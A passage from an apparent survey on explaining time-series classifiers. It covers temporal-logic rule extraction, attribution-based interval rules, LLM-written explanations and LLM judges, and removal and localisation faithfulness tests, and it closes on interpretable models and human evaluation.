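An automaton shows how to compute a classification step by step, but its reader still has to work out what the accepted series have in common. Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, therefore use linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has these operators:

- $\mathsf{X}$ (next): the statement holds at the next position.
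- $\mathsf{F}$ (finally): it holds now or at some later position.
- $\mathsf{G}$ (globally): it holds from now on.
- $\mathsf{U}$ (until): one statement holds until another does.

The rule "at least two rises" becomes

$$\mathsf{F}\,(\text{rise} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{rise}).$$

In English: "At some point the reading rises, and at some later point it rises again."

The LEXR method can explain a network's behaviour on a chosen group of strings, such as those that contain a certain symbol. It alternates between a learner, which finds the smallest formula that fits all the counterexamples so far, and a verifier, which draws random strings and compares the formula with the network. Any string on which they disagree becomes a new counterexample. If there is none, LEXR returns the formula.

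The number of random strings in round $i$ is

$$r_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(i \ln 2 - \ln \delta\right)\right\rceil.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the user will tolerate and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. Ghosh and Neider set both to 0.05, which gives 74 strings in the first round and 199 in the tenth. A formula that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ or more of the strings passes round $i$ with a probability of at most

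$$(1-\varepsilon)^{r_i} \le e^{-\varepsilon r_i} \le 2^{-i}\delta.$$

These probabilities sum to at most $\delta$ over all rounds. So if LEXR stops by itself, there is at least a 95% chance that its formula is wrong on fewer than 5% of strings.

The guarantee applies only if LEXR stops by itself, which requires a formula that fits the network closely enough. Temporal logic cannot express everything that an automaton can. For instance, a two-state automaton can check whether a series has an even number of rises, but no formula can do this for series of every length. In such cases LEXR may run forever, and the user then has to interrupt it and take the latest formula without the guarantee.

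The 5% also refers to strings from the verifier's random source. Random sequences of "rise", "fall" and "flat" hardly ever look like heartbeats, so a formula could be wrong about every realistic heartbeat and still be right on 95% of the random strings. To make the guarantee useful for ECGs, the verifier would have to draw from realistic recordings.

Ghosh and Neider compared LEXR with a method by Mayr and Yovine that extracts automata and uses the same kind of random check. They tested both on six LSTMs trained on strings of symbols and stopped each run after 400 seconds. One LSTM accepted strings that contain the symbol *a*. For strings that also contain *b*, LEXR took 13.5 seconds on average to find a completely accurate formula with five parts. Mayr and Yovine's method took 218 seconds and produced automata with 27 states on average and an accuracy of 98.5%.

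Automata did better in some other cases. One network accepted strings in which *b* directly follows *a*. For those that also contain *c*, the automata were 99% accurate and the formulas 57%. A correct formula exists, but LEXR did not find it in time. On a network trained on a communication protocol, the automata were more accurate for five of ten groups of strings, and the two methods were about equal for the rest.

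LEXR's formulas were usually much smaller than the automata. Ghosh and Neider treat small size as a sign that people will find an explanation easy to understand, but one of their own results suggests that a small formula can still be hard to read. They trained a network on the rule that *b* must directly follow every *a*. The network learned the rule imperfectly, and LEXR returned $\mathsf{G}((\mathsf{X}(c\,\mathsf{U}\,b))\,\mathsf{U}\,(b \vee c))$. That formula has only seven parts, but few engineers could say what it means.

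### Interval rules from attributions

PHAR, the method of Mozolewski and colleagues, does not need a fixed set of symbols. It turns attributions into rules by finding a range of values for each important measurement:

1. Calculate attributions with LIME or SHAP, and keep the measurements with the largest scores, positive or negative.
2. Change these measurements at random, all at once, and run the classifier on each altered series.
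3. For each measurement, find an interval in which the predicted class stays the same.
4. Join the intervals with "and" to form a rule.

Mozolewski and colleagues judge a rule by its length, coverage and confidence. Coverage is the share of test series that satisfy the rule. Confidence is the share of those matching series that the classifier puts in the class named by the rule.

They tested PHAR on 43 datasets, using a network that combines convolution with an LSTM. For comparison they used Anchor, which searches for rules directly, without attributions. Some methods took too long on some of the data, so all three could be compared on only ten datasets. The table gives the medians:

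| Source of the rules | Conditions per rule | Coverage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 7.1 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 13.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Anchor's rules were significantly shorter, but the differences in coverage and confidence were not statistically significant.

High confidence can be misleading when a rule covers very few examples, as the rules for one heartbeat from ECG200 show. Anchor's rule has two conditions: the value at step 42 is at most 0.58, and the value at step 51 is at most 0.23. Its coverage is 0.20 and its confidence is 0.90. The rule from SHAP has 14 conditions and the one from LIME has 36, and both have a coverage of 0.02 and a confidence of 1.00. The test set contained 50 of ECG200's 200 heartbeats, so a coverage of 0.02 corresponds to one heartbeat. That is presumably the heartbeat being explained, in which case the confidence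 is 1.00 only because the classifier's prediction is compared with itself.

PHAR can also merge the rules from several methods. The simplest way is to keep the rule with the highest confidence. This raised the median confidence from 0.85 to 0.97 but reduced coverage from 0.17 to 0.11. For the ECG200 heartbeat, this method selected LIME's rule, which has 36 conditions. Requiring every condition from every rule increased the median length from 24 conditions to 43. The most useful option was probably lasso, a form of regression that drops conditions that add little. It cut the median length from 10.7 conditions to 5.1 and raised confidence from 0.84 to 0.88, with almost no change in coverage.

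These rules are precise, but "the value at step 42 is at most 0.58" is no easier for a cardiologist to interpret than a score for step 42. Mozolewski and colleagues drew the intervals over the trace to help, but did not test the display with experts. The rules also refer to fixed time steps, which suits the single heartbeats of ECG200 but not ten-second recordings.

Several rules can also be equally valid for the same series. Neighbouring measurements tend to move together, so a rule about step 42 and a rule about step 45 may apply to nearly the same set of series. A rule can therefore have high confidence even if the classifier does not rely on the measurements in it. LIME or SHAP determines which measurements appear in a rule, and Mozolewski and colleagues acknowledge that both can produce unstable attributions.

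### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a list of attributions into a paragraph, which saves the reader from having to interpret numbers. Such an explanation can go wrong in two places:

- **Between the attribution and the text:** the attribution shows that a wide QRS complex raised the score for "abnormal", but the text gives the T-wave as the reason.
- **Between the classifier and the attribution:** the attribution wrongly gives the credit to the T-wave, and the text repeats this correctly.

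Both errors lead to the same sentence, so its fluency does not show which one occurred. Comparing the text with the attribution reveals only the first error. Finding the second requires testing the classifier.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, studied what affects the quality of explanations written by language models. They worked on forecasting rather than classification, predicting the weekly electricity use of the house in Sceaux whose readings also appear in the classification archive. They generated 660 explanations using combinations of four forecasting models, three attribution settings (SHAP, LIME or none), three language models and eight ways of writing the prompt. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts and helpfulness.

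The choice of language model had the largest effect on the scores. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and Llama-3-8B 3.90, but DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the judges, which may have raised its score. The best method, which combined seven drafts, scored 4.44. A plain prompt scored almost as high, at 4.35, and the best method used about seven times as many tokens. Asking the model to think step by step lowered the scores.

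Attributions made little difference to the texts' scores. Texts written with them scored slightly higher for relevance to experts (3.97 with SHAP and 3.94 with LIME, against 3.78 without), but attributions had no significant effect on the other three criteria. For accuracy, texts scored 4.49 without attributions, 4.53 with SHAP and 4.57 with LIME.

Attributions may still be necessary. Without them, the language model received the forecast, the input values and the forecasting model's usual error, but nothing about how the forecasting model had used the inputs, so any reason it gave for the forecast was a guess. The judges could not detect wrong guesses, because they checked the text only against the information in the prompt and had instructions not to penalise missing information. A high accuracy score therefore does not show whether the text gives the forecasting model's real reasons.

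A fluent explanation can leave out a lot, as an example from Lukassen and colleagues shows. The forecast is 175.44 kilowatt-hours, 23.44 above the base value of 152. SHAP values should add up to this difference, but the five in the prompt add up to only 5.35. The four inputs missing from the prompt may account for the other 18.09. If so, their combined contribution is larger than the 12.34 for last week's consumption, which the text presents as the strongest factor. The text also suggests that autumn weather may reduce the need for heating and cooling. This could plausibly explain the negative SHAP value for the time of year, but nothing in the prompt supports it.

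Lukassen and colleagues also found that texts about SARIMAX, a classical statistical model, scored lowest. They call this a paradox because statisticians can interpret the model's coefficients directly. They suspect that language models have seen more text about feature importance than about such coefficients, but they did not test this.

### Language models as judges

*TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can judge statements about a time series when they also have the numbers. Its 500 artificial series cover ten types of question, such as whether there is a spike or whether the average shifts. Each series comes with three answers: a correct one with the true values, a partly correct one with numbers that are off by up to 15%, and an incorrect one that denies the pattern or puts it in the wrong place.

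| Model | Wrote a correct answer | Picked the correct answer out of three | Rated a single answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |

A judge that guessed would be right a third of the time in the last two columns, so Claude 3 Haiku and LLaMA 3.1 8B were useless as judges of single answers. All six models are small or well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so these scores do not show what current models can do.

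Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that language models judge explanations much more reliably than they write them. In one example, a series' variability drops at step 45. Qwen 3 8B placed the drop at step 34 in its own answer, but picked the correct answer from the three it was shown.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears in the table. A written answer had to contain the right location and numbers, while a model picking an answer had a one-in-three chance of being right by luck. The incorrect answers were also deliberately wordy and hedged, so a model could have rejected some of them for their style without checking the data. For simple spikes the pattern reversed, and four of the six models wrote correct answers more often than they picked them. Gemma 4 31B, for example, was right 98% of the time when writing and 50% when picking.

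The benchmark also contains no classifier. "There is a spike at step 35" can be a true statement about a series even if the spike did not affect the classifier's prediction. A language model that receives only the raw series and the predicted class can therefore describe the series correctly without explaining the prediction.

A fixed template may be a safer way to make a text match the attributions than checking it with a judge. Sivalingam and colleagues produced their correct answers by inserting computed values into prepared sentences, and a program could insert attributions in the same way. The names, signs and numbers in the text would then always match the attributions. But "the T-wave raised the score by 0.3" would still be wrong if the attribution method had credited the wrong wave.

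## Whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Faithfulness, which researchers also call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, such as whether an attribution credits the wave the model used. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what an expert expects. People easily mistake plausibility for faithfulness because an expert can judge at a glance whether an attribution map looks right but can't see how the network computed its score.

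### When the faithful explanation looks wrong

Suppose a factory trains a network to detect faulty machines from their vibration. Technicians recorded the faulty machines on a test bench, with a sensor that adds a short burst to the signal whenever it starts, and the healthy machines on the factory floor, with a sensor that doesn't. The network learns to classify recordings with a burst as faulty.

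A faithful explanation would highlight the first tenth of a second. An engineer expecting the regular knocks of a damaged bearing might conclude that the explanation method is broken. An explanation that highlighted the knocks would be plausible but false. The engineer would approve the network, which would then miss faulty machines on the factory floor because their recordings contain no burst.

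The engineer's knowledge helps in judging the network only once there is other evidence that the explanation is faithful. *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) describes how the field came to accept this. Early studies compared attributions with the expectations of an observer or a domain expert, which assumes that networks and experts use the same features. Researchers then found that some saliency methods produced maps that appealed to experts but did not depend on the model.

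GRAIL's tests on left-ventricular hypertrophy include a case where faithfulness and plausibility diverge. When Menadjiev and colleagues attributed the score only to parts of the ECG, the QRS complex, which cardiologists would expect to matter most, ranked first in 57.5% of recordings. When they also included age and sex, it ranked first in only 32.5%. Measured faithfulness hardly changed (0.598 and 0.597). A test based on cardiologists' expectations would have scored the explanation with age and sex lower because it showed that the network relied on age.

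### Removal tests and localisation tests

A removal test replaces the highest-ranked measurements with a filler, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. If the attribution is faithful, the score should fall further than it does when the test replaces randomly chosen measurements.

This test assumes that the score falls because the classifier has lost information, but it may fall only because the altered series is unlike anything in the training data. A procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with this by training the network again on altered series. Turbé and colleagues object that the new network may not use the same parts of the signal as the original. Suppose two ECG leads contain the same evidence and the original network uses only lead 1. A faithful map marks lead 1. When lead 1 is removed, the retrained network learns from lead 2 and is just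 as accurate, so the map appears worthless.

A localisation test measures how much of the attribution falls in a region that is known to be informative. Real recordings rarely come with such a region labelled, so researchers usually add a pattern to artificial noise at a place they choose. The test assumes that an accurate network must use the pattern, since nothing else separates the classes. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, warns that this assumption fails if the generated data contain other differences between the classes, which the network can use as a shortcut. The network may also need only part of the pattern. A faithful attribution map would then mark only that part and score lower for leaving out the rest.

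### The 2020 benchmark

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic comparison for multivariate series. It extended the box test that the same group had used on LSTMs a year earlier. Each artificial series had 50 channels and 50 time steps. The researchers combined ten layouts of the informative region with seven kinds of background, from plain noise to noisy sine waves, to make 70 datasets.

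In most layouts, the classes differed within the region by a shift of +1 or −1, as in the earlier test. The region could stay in place or move from series to series. It covered more than 35% of the measurements in the normal version, less than 10% in the small version, and less than 5% in layouts that imitate rare events. In some layouts, the class depended on the region's position rather than its values.

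They applied ten attribution methods to four kinds of network: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which is a convolutional design for long sequences. They reported only on networks that classified more than 95% of the series correctly.

Their removal test differed from earlier ones in two ways. They removed the top-ranked measurements that together held a chosen share of the total attribution, such as 10% or 20%, rather than a fixed number of measurements. They had also made the data themselves, so they knew the background process and could replace the removed measurements with fresh values from it. The replacements therefore introduced nothing foreign to the background.

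Ismail and colleagues then compared the removed measurements with the known region. Precision is the share of the selected measurements that lie in the region, and recall is the share of the region that the method selected. They weighted both by the size of the attributions, because a few measurements often held most of the total attribution.

With every attribution method tested, removing the top-ranked measurements lowered the LSTM's accuracy in much the same way as removing measurements at random. Precision and recall depended more on the type of network than on the attribution method, and no method was clearly best.

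The maps generally identified the right time steps but not which channels mattered within them. If only 5 of the 50 channels matter at step 20, a map that highlights all 50 shows an engineer when something happened but not which sensors registered it. Its recall across the channels is 100%, but its precision is only 10%.

Ismail and colleagues also treated each series as an image and fed the same data to an ordinary convolutional network, whose maps separated the informative channels from the others. Maps for a temporal convolutional network (TCN) were readable when the team rearranged the data into a single long channel, but harder to interpret with two or more channels. They concluded that attributions fail when time and channels are mixed, and left the mathematical reason open.

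The removal and localisation tests disagreed in this benchmark. In most cases, the attribution methods that caused the steepest fall in accuracy in the removal test had the lowest precision and recall in the localisation test.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

As a remedy, Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which scores time steps and channels separately. It works on top of an existing attribution method $R$:

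1. Set all channels at time step $t$ to zero, compute the attribution map again and add up the changes:
$$\Delta_t^{\text{time}}=\sum_{i,s}\left|R_{i,s}(X)-R_{i,s}(\bar X)\right|.$$
Here $\bar X$ is the altered series, and the sum covers every channel $i$ and time step $s$.
2. For each time step whose score exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives the channel score $\Delta_i^{\text{feature}}$.
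3. Multiply the two scores to get the new attribution, $\Delta_i^{\text{feature}}\times\Delta_t^{\text{time}}$.

The table shows the results for a TCN. A higher area under the precision-recall curve is better, while a lower area under the accuracy curve is better because it means accuracy fell faster during removal.

| Method | Precision-recall, fixed box | Precision-recall, moving box | Accuracy curve, fixed box | Accuracy curve, moving box |
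|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 | 64.9 | 95.4 |
| SmoothGrad (average of gradients with added noise) | 0.294 | 0.241 | 64.0 | 92.9 |
| Deep SHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) | 0.344 | 0.288 | 68.3 | 94.1 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 | 62.2 | 84.0 |

Rescaling led on every measure, and Ismail and colleagues call the improvement substantial, but a precision-recall area of 0.399 is still low. These figures do not show whether rescaling also fixes the LSTM's maps. The method is also slow. A ten-second ECG with 1,000 time steps would need 1,000 additional attribution maps before channel scoring begins.

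### Training the network for the test

Turbé and colleagues criticise the 2020 data because the class depends on a constant shift. A network can detect this shift from part of the box, without using the order of the measurements. In plain noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 values from the box would be close to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard error of 0.2. The normal box contains more than 875 values, so a network could ignore most of them and still be right almost every time. A faithful map might therefore have very low recall.

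Their own artificial data require the network to measure frequencies. Each series has six channels of slow sine waves, each 500 time steps long. Two randomly chosen channels each also contain a 100-step burst of faster waves, with frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$ between 10 and 50. Some of the other channels contain square waves as a distraction. The class depends on whether $f_1+f_2$ reaches 60, so the network generally needs both bursts.

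To make removal a fairer test, they also replaced a random share of the measurements in each training batch, up to 80%, with random noise in blocks of one to seven time steps. During the test, they replaced the top-ranked measurements with the same kind of noise, which the networks had learned to handle.

Replacing random blocks of the input with filler during training largely solves the problem of unfamiliar fillers without retraining, but only for networks trained this way from the start. The match between training and testing is also imperfect, because random blocks rarely remove only the main spike of a heartbeat.

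Turbé and colleagues measure the relative fall in the class score,

$$\tilde S=\frac{S(X)-S(\bar X)}{S(X)},$$

where $S$ is the class probability and $\bar X$ is the altered series. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.36, then $\tilde S$ is 0.6. They plot $\tilde S$ against the share of measurements removed and take the area under the curve. Let $A_{\text{top}}$ be this area when removal starts with the highest-ranked measurements, and $A_{\text{bottom}}$ the area when it starts with the lowest-ranked ones that still have a positive attribution. A good method has a large $A_{\text{top}}$ and a small $A_{\text{bottom}}$. Their combined measure is

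$$\frac{A_{\text{top}}\,(1-A_{\text{bottom}})}{A_{\text{top}}+(1-A_{\text{bottom}})}.$$

They describe this as a harmonic mean, but the formula lacks the usual factor of two, so a perfect method would score 0.5 instead of 1.

The table gives $A_{\text{top}}$ for the artificial data and for an ECG task. In the ECG task, the networks had to detect right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the right ventricle.

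| Method | BiLSTM, artificial | BiLSTM, ECG | Convolutional, artificial | Convolutional, ECG | Transformer, artificial | Transformer, ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.348 | 0.757 | 0.341 | 0.943 | 0.619 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.326 | 0.659 | 0.313 | 0.929 | 0.581 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.392 | 0.262 | 0.673 | 0.357 | 0.943 | 0.584 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.439 | 0.156 | 0.717 | 0.465 | 0.800 | 0.539 |
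| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.099 | 0.335 | 0.025 | 0.362 | 0.150 |
| Random order | 0.302 | 0.088 | 0.312 | 0.047 | 0.407 | 0.156 |

Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orders of the measurements, was best or tied for best in every column except the one for the convolutional network on ECGs, but it took the most computation. For a BiLSTM, integrated gradients came second and is an alternative that needs less computation. Unlike in the 2020 benchmark, the better methods clearly beat a random order on a recurrent network, although the two studies used different networks, data and training.

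Turbé and colleagues write that removing the top-ranked measurements systematically lowered the score more than removing random ones. Their results do not support this for KernelSHAP, which did worse than the random order in four of the nine combinations of network and dataset. It probably had too few samples for the thousands of measurements in each series.

They also tested whether the sizes of the attributions are meaningful. If they are, removing measurements that hold 30% of the total positive attribution should lower the score 30% as much as removing all measurements with positive attribution. No method followed this pattern. An attribution of 0.10 therefore suggests that a measurement mattered more than one with 0.05, but not that it accounts for a tenth of the prediction.

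In the ECG example, the map from Shapley value sampling marked a compact region that matches a feature cardiologists use to diagnose right bundle branch block. It also showed that the network relied almost entirely on one lead, whereas cardiologists also have criteria for other leads. A hospital would want to know this, because the network could fail if an electrode for that lead came loose.

Average scores can hide failures on individual series. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, removed the 15% of measurements that DeepSHAP ranked highest, and the score fell by 0.66 on average. For some series it hardly fell, and the marked points were scattered across the series instead of clustered on the informative waves. A small fall does not prove that a map is wrong, since removing good evidence changes little when a series lies far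 from the boundary between the classes. But a cardiologist has to act on the map for one patient, and a good average does not guarantee that this map is accurate.

### Why the verdict can depend on the class

A removal test can rate an attribution method highly for one class and poorly for another in the same dataset. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) examines when this happens, using eight simple generated datasets. Each series has 150 time steps of noise and one pattern at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Both classes have the same kind of pattern, but in class 1 it is either twice as tall or twice as long as in class 0.

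They explained two convolutional networks with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. For the removal test, they replaced measurements one at a time, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. The degradation score is the average difference in the predicted probability between the two orders:

$$DS=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p_i^{\text{least first}}-p_i^{\text{most first}}\right).$$

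If the probability averages 0.8 when the least relevant measurements go first and 0.3 when the most relevant do, the degradation score is 0.5.

For the localisation test, they computed the area under the precision-recall curve and corrected it for the length of the pattern, since even a random map looks better when the pattern is long. If the pattern covers a share $q$ of the series, the corrected score is

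$$\frac{\text{area}-q}{1-q}.$$

A random map scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

The localisation test favoured class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal test favoured class 0 in six. These scores are for occlusion on one of the networks, with sine waves of different heights and zero as the filler:

| Test | Class 0 (lower wave) | Class 1 (taller wave) |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 0.308 | 0.681 |
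| Removal | 0.561 | 0.231 |

Occlusion appears to explain class 1 much better under the localisation test, but the removal test gives the opposite result. For individual series, the two tests' results were almost unrelated, with average rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.29.

Baer and colleagues conclude that one test measures the model's sensitivity, while the localisation test measures overlap with the pattern. The localisation test may also be too strict. For level shifts, the attributions seemed to concentrate on the points where the level changed. Those points may be all a network needs to classify the series, but a map that marks only them overlaps little with the pattern. Another possible reason for the differences between classes is that a two-class network can detect evidence for only one class and assign a series to the other by default. Removing parts of a series from the default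 class would then hardly lower the score for that class.

Baer and colleagues standardised the series before training, which might also have created a shortcut. If they standardised each series separately, the background noise would differ between the classes. For a level shift over 40% of the series, the noise outside the pattern would have a standard deviation of about 0.90 with a shift of 1 and about 0.71 with a shift of 2. A network could then often recognise the class from the background alone. If it did, a faithful map would mark background measurements, which count as wrong in the localisation test.

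The experiment covered only univariate series with a single local pattern, and it included no recurrent networks. But if the tests give conflicting results on data this simple, an average over both classes is weak evidence on real recordings. Researchers should at least report the results for each class separately.

The software package xaitimesynth makes localisation tests easier to repeat. For each class, the user chooses a background and a pattern, along with the pattern's length and position. The package adds the pattern to the background and records where it lies. The data can have several channels, with the patterns aligned or independent. The package then scores attribution maps with measures such as the share of total attribution that falls on the pattern and whether the highest value falls there. Baer wrote it because each research group had been building its own artificial data.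 Shared data make results easier to compare, but they cannot show whether a network uses the pattern at all, or which part of it the network uses.

### The filler can decide the winner

Menadjiev and colleagues scored GRAIL and 12 other methods, including WindowSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for windows of time steps. They used two procedures to remove a region of the series. One replaces the region with a generated curve, as GRAIL itself does, and the other replaces it with a neutral filler that need not look realistic. The score is the rank correlation between a method's attributions and the effects of removal.

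| Dataset | Series tested | GRAIL, generated filler | GRAIL, neutral filler | WindowSHAP, generated filler | WindowSHAP, neutral filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30 | 0.872 | −0.184 | −0.298 | 0.548 |
| Synthetic with extra variables | 30 | 0.921 | 0.219 | 0.070 | 0.275 |
| ECG | 100 | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.625 | 0.506 |
| Engine sensor (FordA) | 24 | 0.864 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.386 |
| Semiconductor sensor (Wafer) | 24 | 0.542 | −0.079 | 0.020 | 0.157 |

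On the first synthetic dataset, each method scored well with one filler and negatively with the other. A negative score means that the regions a method ranked highest tended to have the smallest effects. The classifier and the attributions were the same in both tests. Each method did better when the test removed regions in roughly the way the method does, which Menadjiev and colleagues compare to teaching to the test.

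They also write that GRAIL "still wins on real data" with the neutral filler, but their results contradict this. Eight of the 12 rivals scored higher than GRAIL on ECGs, ten did on Wafer and all 12 did on FordA. On another ECG dataset, with 20 series, GRAIL came close, scoring 0.535 compared with 0.611 for KernelSHAP. With the generated filler, GRAIL does lead on every dataset, as they claim.

The size of that lead is less certain. The score of 0.872 comes from 30 synthetic series. In two other experiments on synthetic data in the same paper, with 80 and 40 scores, the same default settings gave 0.620 and 0.662. Both are still far above the competing methods' scores on the 30 series, which were all negative.

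The generated filler also fits the synthetic data poorly. Menadjiev and colleagues measured a statistical distance of 2.24 between regenerated and original regions on synthetic data, compared with 0.36 on ECGs. The largest reversal therefore occurred where the generated curves were least realistic. When they replaced the default generator with a trained neural network, GRAIL's score with the neutral filler rose from −0.092 to 0.335, while its score with the generated filler fell only from 0.662 to 0.610.

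A removal test can show whether an attribution predicts the effect of replacing part of the series in one particular way. A cardiologist who wants to know how the classifier's output would change if a beat were normal needs a test that substitutes realistic normal beats. An engineer worried about a sensor dropping out needs one that substitutes a flat line. If a method scores well with both replacements, there is less reason to suspect that the choice of replacement inflated its score.

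### Whether interpretable models should replace post-hoc explanations

These disagreements strengthen the case for models that people can read directly. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AnchorMoE* that a post-hoc method computes its explanation separately from the prediction, so someone has to check the explanation from outside, and that check may be unreliable. If the prediction is a sum of visible parts, those parts are the explanation and there is no second model to check.

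*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises further criticisms before answering them. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and give no access to its actual mechanism. Later mathematical work found that producing explanations that are both readable and exactly faithful is computationally infeasible for most non-trivial models. Other researchers proved that widely used attribution methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Critics in medicine warn of false hope, because a convincing explanation can give doctors an unjustified sense of understanding.

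Oh replies that an explanation can be useful without being completely true. Scientists often learn from simplified models, as long as they know the models' limits and test their implications. Oh also separates understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. If an attribution suggests that an unfamiliar part of the heartbeat predicts a disease, researchers can test that idea on new patients, and it may be right even if the attribution described the network imperfectly.

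This is a good defence of post-hoc methods as a source of hypotheses, which is the use Oh has in mind. It is a much weaker defence of using them for decisions about individuals. A doctor who asks why a network flagged a patient wants to know about the network, and has to act before any later experiment can correct the answer. Oh also requires that the methods be tested empirically, but the tests available for time series often disagree.

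The usual practical objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, provide evidence from a network with a built-in explanation. TimeSliver cuts a series into short, overlapping segments and describes each one in two ways: with learned filters, and by counting how often the values fall into each of several ranges. For segment $k$, let $Q_{kj}$ be the response of filter $j$ and $Z_{ki}$ the frequency of range $i$. The network multiplies the two and adds up the results over all segments:

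$$P_{ij}=\sum_k Z_{ki}Q_{kj}.$$

A linear layer turns these totals into class scores, so it is possible to trace how much each segment added.

Pandey and colleagues compared TimeSliver with 19 other classifiers on 26 multivariate datasets. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

| Type of data | TimeSliver | Best other classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical signals from the body | 66.9 | 66.8 |
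| Motion | 90.9 | 96.4 |
| Audio | 55.2 | 63.3 |
| Gestures and digits as coordinates | 93.6 | 98.3 |
| Other | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| All 26 datasets | 75.6 | 74.3 |

TimeSliver had the highest average accuracy, so a built-in explanation does not have to lower that average. But for motion, audio, coordinates and other data, the best alternative was 4.7 to 8.1 points more accurate. A factory or clinic usually has one type of data and can choose the classifier that suits it. The comparison also leaves out HIVE-COTE 2.0, the leading multivariate classifier.

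The evidence that TimeSliver's explanations are better is also mixed. On four artificial datasets, its areas under the precision-recall curve were between 0.94 and 0.99. On a version of Turbé and colleagues' frequency task, it scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best alternative. However, most of the alternatives were applied to a different network, so the gap reflects differences between the networks as well as the explanations. On real recordings, Pandey and colleagues kept only the top-ranked time steps and retrained several networks on them. TimeSliver barely beat integrated gradients, with areas of 14.5 versus 14.2 on brain recordings and 15.0 versus 14.8 on engine sensor data.

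Before reporting the contributions, TimeSliver also divides each one by the largest contribution of any segment to the same total and separates positive from negative effects. The reported attributions therefore no longer add up to the class score, so even this built-in explanation needs testing.

AnchorMoE keeps the sum exact. It divides a series into patches and sends each patch to small specialised networks called experts. The score for class $c$ is

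$$u_c=\sum_p A_{p,c},$$

where $A_{p,c}$ is the contribution of patch $p$. If three patches contribute 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 2.0. Xie and colleagues report that its accuracy rivals that of leading classifiers.

They also point out that an exact sum does not make a model trustworthy, because if the model relies on background noise, the sum will accurately show that reliance. Such a model, trained on the vibration recordings, would still learn to detect the burst from the test bench. But the sum would show that most of the score came from the first patch, and the engineer could not attribute that result to an error in a separate explanation method.

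Contributions that add up exactly to the score can still mislead someone who reads them as independent causes. AnchorMoE describes each patch partly by comparing it with the average of all patches in the series, so changing one heartbeat changes that average and the contributions of the other heartbeats. If a patch contributes 1.5 to a score of 2.0, replacing it might lower the score by more or less than 1.5. A cardiologist would still need a removal test, with a suitable filler in place of the patch, to find out how much.

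## Whether an explanation helps its users

Removal tests compare an explanation with the model, and localisation tests compare it with a known pattern. Neither requires anyone to look at the explanation, so finding out whether it helps a cardiologist or an engineer takes experiments with people.

### Three levels of evaluation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation in 2017, and most of the researchers cited below place their studies on that scale. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (Saluja, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) describes the levels as follows. In functionally grounded evaluation, a formula scores the explanation without involving people, as in a removal test. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people use the explanation to do a simplified task, such as guessing the model's output. In application-grounded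 evaluation, domain experts or end users work with the explanation on the task it is meant for.

Saluja and colleagues call application-grounded evaluation the best of the three kinds because it tests an explanation against the system's actual purpose, but it is also the most expensive. They consider formulas well suited to models that people have already evaluated. Research on time series has mostly used formulas alone, without first having people evaluate the models.

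### A measure for each need

People want different things from an explanation, and each need calls for its own measure:

| What the user needs | What to measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To predict the model | How often the person predicts its output correctly | An engineer says which vibration recordings the network will call faulty |
| To spot its errors | How many wrong outputs the person rejects, and how many right ones the person accepts | A cardiologist overrules a false "abnormal" |
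| To decide better | Accuracy of the person's own decision, with and without the explanation | Cardiologists diagnose with the network's score alone, or with the score and an explanation |
| To act on the result | What happens afterwards | A technician reattaches a loose electrode, and the second ECG is readable |
| To feel satisfied | Answers to a questionnaire | An operator rates how well they understand the model |

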